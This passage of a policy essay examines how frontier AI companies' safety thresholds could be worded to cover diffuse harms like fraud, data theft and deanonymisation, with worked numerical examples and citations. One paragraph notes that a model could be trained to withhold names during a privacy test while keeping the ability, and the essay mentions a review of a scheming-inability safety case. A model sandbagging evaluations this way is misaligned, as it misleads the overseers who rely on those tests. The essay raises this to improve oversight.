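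But usage policies mainly bind users, and they rarely require a company to withhold a model that would make fraud much easier. Harms that OpenAI leaves out of its framework are also not subject to the procedures that accompany its thresholds. For the capabilities it tracks, OpenAI's staff write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, a board committee oversees the decisions, and employees can report suspected violations. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Neither company's framework requires a similar account of how much fraud or loss of privacy a new model is likely to cause.

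Still, thresholds are less firm than this contrast suggests, because the companies write them, interpret the test results and can revise the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether companies comply, and that no standardised external audits exist. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. A company can therefore justify a fast release while claiming to meet much the same safety commitments as its competitors. The paper develops common thresholds as a remedy, but only for hacking, biological risk and automated AI research. If companies adopted only these, diffuse harm would still have no threshold of its own.

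Raman and colleagues want researchers and civil society to assess how severe society-wide harms are, governments to set the acceptable level, and developers to stay below it. They cite a survey of experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

The law already restricts some diffuse harms more firmly than a threshold does. The EU's ban on AI systems designed to make realistic intimate imagery applies regardless of the underlying model's capability. Data-protection and consumer laws can lead to penalties that no company would impose on itself. But regulators mostly use those laws after the harm has begun, and some, such as Canada's Privacy Commissioner in the Grok case, can only recommend changes. The claim that no other rule is as firm as a threshold is strongest for fraud and for identifying anonymous people, because few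 rules require developers to address either before releasing a capable model.

### Whether a threshold is the right remedy

Even if all four premises were true, a capability threshold might be the wrong remedy. Diffuse harm depends heavily on how many people use a model and what they use it for. A model that is only modestly useful for fraud but has hundreds of millions of users could do more damage than a far more capable one with a thousand users.

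Raman and colleagues make some allowance for this by suggesting that, for harms that compound or depend on context, companies might limit certain uses of a model instead of halting its development. For discrimination, they recommend regular audits that compare outcomes for different groups. A ratio between the groups' outcomes of 0.8 to 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a lender's model approved 60 per cent of one group's applications and 42 per cent of another's, the ratio would be 0.7, outside that range. This is a threshold for a diffuse harm, but it is based on a model's results instead of its capabilities, and auditors can apply it fully only after the lender starts using the model.

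A longer list of thresholds could also weaken attention to the worst risks. In 2025, Meta gave a similar reason for its narrow scope, saying it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Fraud is hardly theoretical, but adding a threshold for it could still take effort away from catastrophic risks.

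Suppose a company's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If work on a fraud threshold distracted staff enough to raise that chance by a hundredth of its value, the expected toll would rise by ten deaths a year. At $10 million per life, close to the figure American regulators use, those deaths would cost $100 million a year, which would cancel the whole benefit of preventing the 200,000 extra frauds in the earlier invented example.

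These numbers show how little distraction it would take, but not that any would occur. Experts on fraud are rarely experts on viruses, and a company could hire more of both. Repeated alarms seem a greater danger. If nearly every new model crossed the fraud threshold, managers would get used to approving releases after an alarm, and they might treat the next alarm about weapons the same way.

Raman and colleagues also offer the companies some support, suggesting that it may be appropriate to begin with risks that society has fewer feasible defences against. They observe that physical defences against weapons are often slower and more expensive than software repairs. This difference is a good reason to deal with engineered epidemics before fraud, since a bank can block a payment faster than anyone can develop a vaccine. It is a weaker reason to leave fraud out altogether, and it hardly applies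 to exposed medical records, for which there is almost no remedy.

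## How a threshold could be worded to include diffuse harm

A threshold that covers fraud, data theft or loss of privacy needs wording that a company could apply to a model, which published proposals rarely provide. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), existing thresholds and red lines for AI are largely qualitative or describe capabilities. In SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

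Vague wording can leave reviewers to decide for themselves what counts as severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the outside reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in economic losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They had consulted New York's law and a British government scale, both of which count harm from a single incident and so leave out most diffuse harm.

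METR (2025) has released a public-domain example framework with blank sections for companies to complete, so another threshold would be easy to include. It is harder to decide what to add up, how large the total must be and what the company must then do. The indented examples illustrate several ways drafters could change the wording, and no company has adopted them.

### Adding up a year's harm

A threshold that includes diffuse harm could read, "A model reaches this threshold if its release is likely to add more than $1 billion a year to the combined losses from all incidents of data theft and fraud, compared with a world without generative AI."

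A company applying this wording would estimate:

added harm per year = added incidents × people per incident × loss per person

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model leads to 400 more data breaches a year, each affecting 250,000 people who lose $40 on average. Each breach costs $10 million, one hundredth of California's $1 billion limit, so none would count under a single-incident clause. Together, they cost 400 × $10 million = $4 billion a year, four times the limit.

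However, $4 billion is only 2 per cent of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure for severe harm. OpenAI's definition already allows separate incidents to add up, so changing the counting unit would not be enough to bring these breaches under it. The change would matter mainly for the laws of California and New York, and for companies that copy their wording.

Drafters could borrow from existing definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note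 in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

Combining incidents by cause is narrower than adding up a whole year's incidents. If 150 of the 400 breaches used the same trick to get past the model's safeguards, they would count as one incident costing $1.5 billion, while the other 250 would still count separately. A company would then have an interest in finding that every thief used a different trick. Insurers have the opposite interest. In an example from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a breach affecting 100,000 customers leads to 50 lawsuits, but the insurer pays at most $5 million because its limit applies to the underlying error, not to each lawsuit. The wording should settle how to group incidents before anyone knows who would benefit.

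*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies a similar formula to cyberattacks. The annual harm from each kind of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm added by AI is this figure minus the same product for a world without AI. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. About 73 per cent of that would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where no single attack is close to catastrophic.

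Even this total is only about a third of $200 billion. It rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the total changes in proportion to that estimate. At the top of the range the model would add $136 billion, still too little to meet OpenAI's definition, and at the bottom it would add about $14 billion, far above California's figure. Most of the other inputs are assumptions made for the model, including the large share from simple attacks. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the harm from simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

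A threshold based on total annual harm requires safeguards that limit the volume of misuse, because the harm depends on how many criminals can use the model and how often. By the paper's central figures, a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion. The company might check users' identities, limit how many organisations one account can probe, and offer the strongest abilities only to approved customers. The paper doesn't show that any existing safeguards achieve this reduction.

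A company could stay under the limit by choosing data that gives a low estimate of harm. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Starting from that figure instead of $500 billion would reduce the estimate of the model's added harm from $67.9 billion to about $2.3 billion. A company could also divide the harm among versions of its model. In the example with 400 breaches, a company that released a new version every three months could attribute $1 billion to each, and none would exceed the limit. The wording should therefore count the combined harm from all of a company's models.

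### Dividing the harm among companies

The example's $4 billion assumes that one model caused all 400 extra breaches. Crime statistics would show only the increase, which might also be due to new criminal gangs, neglected software or better reporting. If the model caused a tenth of the extra breaches, it added 40 breaches and $0.4 billion, which is below California's limit as well as OpenAI's.

Attribution becomes harder when several companies offer similar models. Suppose that ten equally capable models together cause the 400 extra breaches, and that criminals use them equally but would switch to another if one company turned them away. One company could measure its own added harm in at least three ways:

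| What the company calculates | Added breaches | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| How many breaches would disappear if it alone withdrew its model | 0 | $0 |
| Its equal share of the breaches that all ten models cause | 40 | $0.4 billion |
| How many breaches its model would cause if it were the only one | 400 | $4 billion |

If all ten companies used the first method, each would report no added harm, even though withdrawing all ten models would prevent 400 breaches. Equal shares add up to the right total, but each is below $1 billion, so no company would have to act. Under the third method, every company crosses the threshold. The results add up to $40 billion, ten times the real harm, which would be absurd in a lawsuit over damages. Overcounting matters less for a threshold, which only has to identify the companies that need safeguards, and here all ten do.

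The third method in effect compares each model with a world without such models. Several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, but SaferAI's review and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both criticise this moving baseline. Raman and colleagues object most strongly when a developer uses its own earlier releases to justify a new model that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw it after release.

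A threshold could also apply to the industry as a whole. For instance, if all frontier models together added more than $1 billion a year in harm, every company that accounted for at least 5 per cent of the models' use would have to strengthen its safeguards. The OECD's definition lends some support to this approach because it refers to "one or more AI systems". But somebody would have to collect figures from competing companies, and no company could tell from its own tests whether the industry had exceeded the threshold.

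Uncertainty about causes also affects how a company should interpret its estimate. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing a limit with either the average estimate or the upper end of its range. If a company's average estimate is $0.4 billion, below the limit, but the true figure could plausibly be $4 billion, above the limit, only the second test would lead it to act. The researchers recommend gathering more data when the range includes the limit. That is sensible, but for fraud and data theft the range might include the limit for years.

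### Counting people instead of dollars

An illustrative wording is "A model reaches this threshold if it is likely to lead to additional thefts of sensitive personal records affecting more than 5 million people a year."

By this measure, the 400 breaches affect 100 million people. If the model caused only a tenth of them, it would still have exposed 10 million people, twice the limit. This change in attribution reversed the result when harm was measured in dollars. It does not do so here, although it would if the limit were 20 million. Counting people also avoids having to put a price on a leaked diagnosis.

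American health-privacy law uses such a count. A rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and insurers to tell patients when someone has improperly obtained their unprotected records. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital or insurer must also notify the federal government within 60 days of discovering it. It must still report smaller breaches to the government, but can do so together after the end of the year.

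The second part of the rule matters for diffuse harm because a framework that copied only the 500-person line would not count a campaign made up of smaller breaches. If thieves took 499 records from each of 200,000 clinics, they would expose almost 100 million people, but no breach would reach 500. The campaign could still show up in an annual total that included small breaches.

DORA's test for financial firms combines several measures, which Gomez and colleagues list as more than 100,000 affected clients or 10 per cent of users, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. The percentage is useful for small organisations, since a clinic that lost the records of all its 10,000 patients would far exceed 10 per cent despite being well short of 100,000 people. Gomez and colleagues contrast these graduated limits with California's, under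 which a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would probably not count.

The drawback of counting victims is that someone whose email address leaks counts as much as someone whose psychiatric notes leak, so the threshold depends heavily on what the wording includes as "sensitive". A narrow list would miss harmful combinations of ordinary facts, while a broad one would make the threshold so easy to cross that crossing it would give a company little information. Repeat victims also complicate the count, because 100 million stolen records might belong to 60 million people.

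A company would have to estimate these numbers from tests of hacking ability and from past breaches. The obvious safeguards would detect work on large collections of personal data, such as matching names across stolen files. They would also interrupt honest work by hospitals and charities, a problem that refusing to write malware mostly avoids.

### A line for violations of rights

A line for rights would need neither a financial loss nor a minimum number of victims. For privacy, it could describe an ability that companies already know how to test:

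A threshold could read: "A model reaches this threshold if it can identify the owners of at least a quarter of the anonymous accounts in a standard test, with at least 90 per cent of its identifications correct, for less than $10 per person. This applies whether or not anyone loses money as a result."

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a precedent for assessing such risks in advance. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Examples in the law include large-scale use of health data and systematic, large-scale monitoring of public places. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high without further measures, the organisation must consult the data-protection regulator before it starts.

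An AI company could adopt the same sequence. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to publish an assessment, make the model refuse requests to identify private individuals, and have outsiders review it before release. The GDPR doesn't require this for most misuse of a model, because its duty to assess the impact falls on whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, and the nurse's manager who unmasks her account, or a stalker who does something similar, is unlikely to carry out that assessment.

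Raman and colleagues recommend several thresholds that depend more on the kind of harm than on its amount. One applies when a model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, in which they include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Another applies when AI-assisted methods outpace existing techniques for obtaining sensitive information or cloning identities for successful fraud. They also note that a model with even a slight risk of privacy breaches may be unsuitable for handling health or voter records but suitable for other work. In that case, the safeguard would be to forbid some uses rather than withhold the model.

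General references to rights are harder to apply. The EU's definition of a serious AI incident includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues object that before a company can use this as a trigger, someone must list all the relevant duties, decide what infringes each of them, and find signs of infringement in the company's own data. A company could promise in its framework to prevent "serious violations of human rights", but such broad wording would give its testing team nothing to measure.

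A specific test avoids that problem but is easier to game. A company could choose accounts with few posts, which are harder to identify, and report a low score. It could also train the model to withhold names during the test even though it could still find them. An outside body would need to choose the accounts, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Even a good test would not stop lawful surveillance by a government customer, unless the company treated such surveillance as a violation regardless of local law.

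### Extra weight for vulnerable victims

Gomez and colleagues want severity scales to take account of who the victims are. Identical chatbot replies, for instance, may be harmless to most users but dangerous to someone with psychosis. They call the adjustment a vulnerability modifier. In a threshold it could take the form of a multiplier:

> *Illustrative wording:* When estimating harm for this threshold, the company will multiply the dollar value of a loss by five if it falls on a child or on someone who would lose more than a quarter of their savings.

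If one-tenth of the losses in the example fell on such people, the weighted total would be $4 billion × (0.9 + 0.1 × 5), or $5.6 billion. If the model caused only a tenth of the breaches, the total would rise from $0.4 billion to $0.56 billion, still below $1 billion. It would take a multiplier of 16 to reach $1 billion in that case, and a multiplier of 491 to reach $200 billion with all 400 breaches. A multiplier of 16 isn't outlandish, since on the economists' assumption described earlier the pensioner's loss of $2,000 was about 127 times as bad as the richer victim's. But the choice of multiplier could easily decide whether the total reaches a threshold, and the right multiplier can't be determined by measurement.

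The company would also have to know who the victims are. According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers already predict some users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but do not use these findings to judge how severe an incident is. This information could help when a chatbot harms the person using it, but it doesn't cover strangers whose records a thief steals with the model's help. For data theft, a company might give more weight to breaches of hospitals, schools and care homes, which is crude but doesn't require collecting more private information about the victims.

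Companies could weaken the rule by how they define vulnerability. If they included everyone over 65, many wealthy people would count five times, while a poor man of 40 would count once. If they included only people with a medical diagnosis, they would miss most of the lonely and indebted people whom scammers target. The multiplier may therefore be more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether a model crosses a line. A company doesn't need an exact figure to justify stricter settings for children or better refusals of requests to deceive older people.

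### Acting on harm seen after release

The wordings so far depend on forecasts or tests before release. A company could also commit itself to act on what it finds once people are using a model:

For example, a threshold could read, "If confirmed use of a model for fraud rises more than 25 per cent above its average for the previous four quarters, the company will strengthen its safeguards within 30 days. If the rise continues for another quarter, the company will withdraw the features involved."

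Gomez and colleagues arrived at a similar idea when they tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. The criteria worked reliably for severe incidents with a clear beginning and link to AI. They worked less well for "standing conditions", the researchers' term for continuing, low-level harms to large populations. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule triggered by the mere presence of such harm would lead to an escalation every week, while a rule that required a distinct incident might never lead to one.

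They therefore propose that companies react to abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, much as banks monitor fraud losses and act when these exceed an agreed tolerance. Companies would first have to agree on categories. The signs that OpenAI counts only partly overlap with what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential", so nobody can combine the two companies' figures. Companies would then need to measure continuously instead of running occasional studies, and only then could they set sensible tolerances.

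OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document about legal duties, already has a place for such a rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. A sustained rise in fraud could be one such condition. California's reporting duties are less suitable because they concern particular incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none of the regulations it examines defines the general term "incident".

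The baseline also matters. Under the illustrative wording, fraud could grow by 8 per cent every quarter without the company ever having to act, because each quarter's figure would be only about 21 per cent above the average for the previous four quarters. After three years, fraud would be two and a half times as common. Comparing each quarter with the model's first year on the market would prevent this, if the company also adjusted for growth in the number of users.

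A more basic weakness is that an AI company can read a suspicious conversation but rarely learns about the theft that follows. The bank that sees the theft has no access to the conversation. Gomez and colleagues add that developers, who see most of the early warning signs, have the least incentive to report them. A company that looked less carefully would find less fraud and stay within its tolerance, so outsiders would need to audit how it searches as well as what it finds.

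Monitoring also costs money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A promise to withdraw features works only for models that run on the company's own computers. If a company lets people download a model, a threshold can change the outcome only if it applies before release.

### A lower tier with lighter safeguards

None of these changes brings the 400 breaches anywhere near $200 billion without an absurd multiplier. OpenAI set its limit high on purpose, and lowering it to $1 billion would require the same safeguards for a wave of data theft as for a biological weapon. A second limit below the first would avoid this:

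> A company could word the lower level this way: "A model reaches this level if it is likely, over a year, to add more than $1 billion in losses or to add thefts of sensitive records affecting more than 5 million people. Before release, the company will publish its estimate and adopt proportionate safeguards against the main forms of misuse. It will review both every six months. It need not pause development."

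If the model caused all 400 breaches, it would reach the lower level on both counts. If it caused only 40, it would still reach that level through the number of people. Google's tracked levels and the three cyberattack tiers in OpenAI's legal document show that a company can run a lower tier alongside its main one.

Lighter consequences may also make companies more willing to look for small increases in risk. Raman and colleagues warn against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, because that would discourage honest measurement. They would respond to a small increase with more tests and safeguards. They also recommend setting the intolerable level at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe, to leave a margin of safety.

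*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a series of minimum thresholds for hacking ability that would apply to every company. A model would reach the lowest threshold once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate clearly above zero, using a fixed amount of computing power. Earlier models never completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This threshold is easy to audit because nobody has to justify a specific success rate.

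It fits diffuse harm poorly, though. The same paper estimates that most of the added losses come from phishing and other simple attacks, which don't require a model that can take over a corporate network. A weaker model with many more users could do much of that damage without reaching the lowest level. According to the paper, the level doesn't depend on this estimate, but a company that relied on the level alone would overlook the largest part of the estimated losses.

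The EU's Digital Services Act takes the opposite approach and starts from the number of users. Online platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties. They must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to privacy, other fundamental rights and children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. These duties apply even if regulators haven't shown that a platform has caused harm.

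The same number could bring an AI model into a lower tier:

> *Illustrative wording:* Any model with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU is at the lower level, whatever its test results.

A threshold based on user numbers would avoid disputes over attribution, since a company can count its users far more easily than the frauds they commit. It would also cover an old, unremarkable model that no capability test would flag. But it would miss a small service that criminals prefer because it has no safeguards, and a company might divide its users among several products to keep each below the threshold. A duty to assess risks also doesn't guarantee a good assessment, as X showed when it left Grok out of its reports.

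If nearly every popular model belongs to the lower tier, staff may treat its safeguards as paperwork, which is a version of the objection that a longer list weakens attention to the worst risks. A company might also move an inconvenient harm down from the main tier and present the change as an extension of its framework. To guard against these problems, it could give the lower tier its own staff and budget, and promise to explain publicly any transfer between the tiers. The lower tier would still have drawbacks, but a company could adopt it without first deciding how a lost hour or a leaked diagnosis compares with a death.
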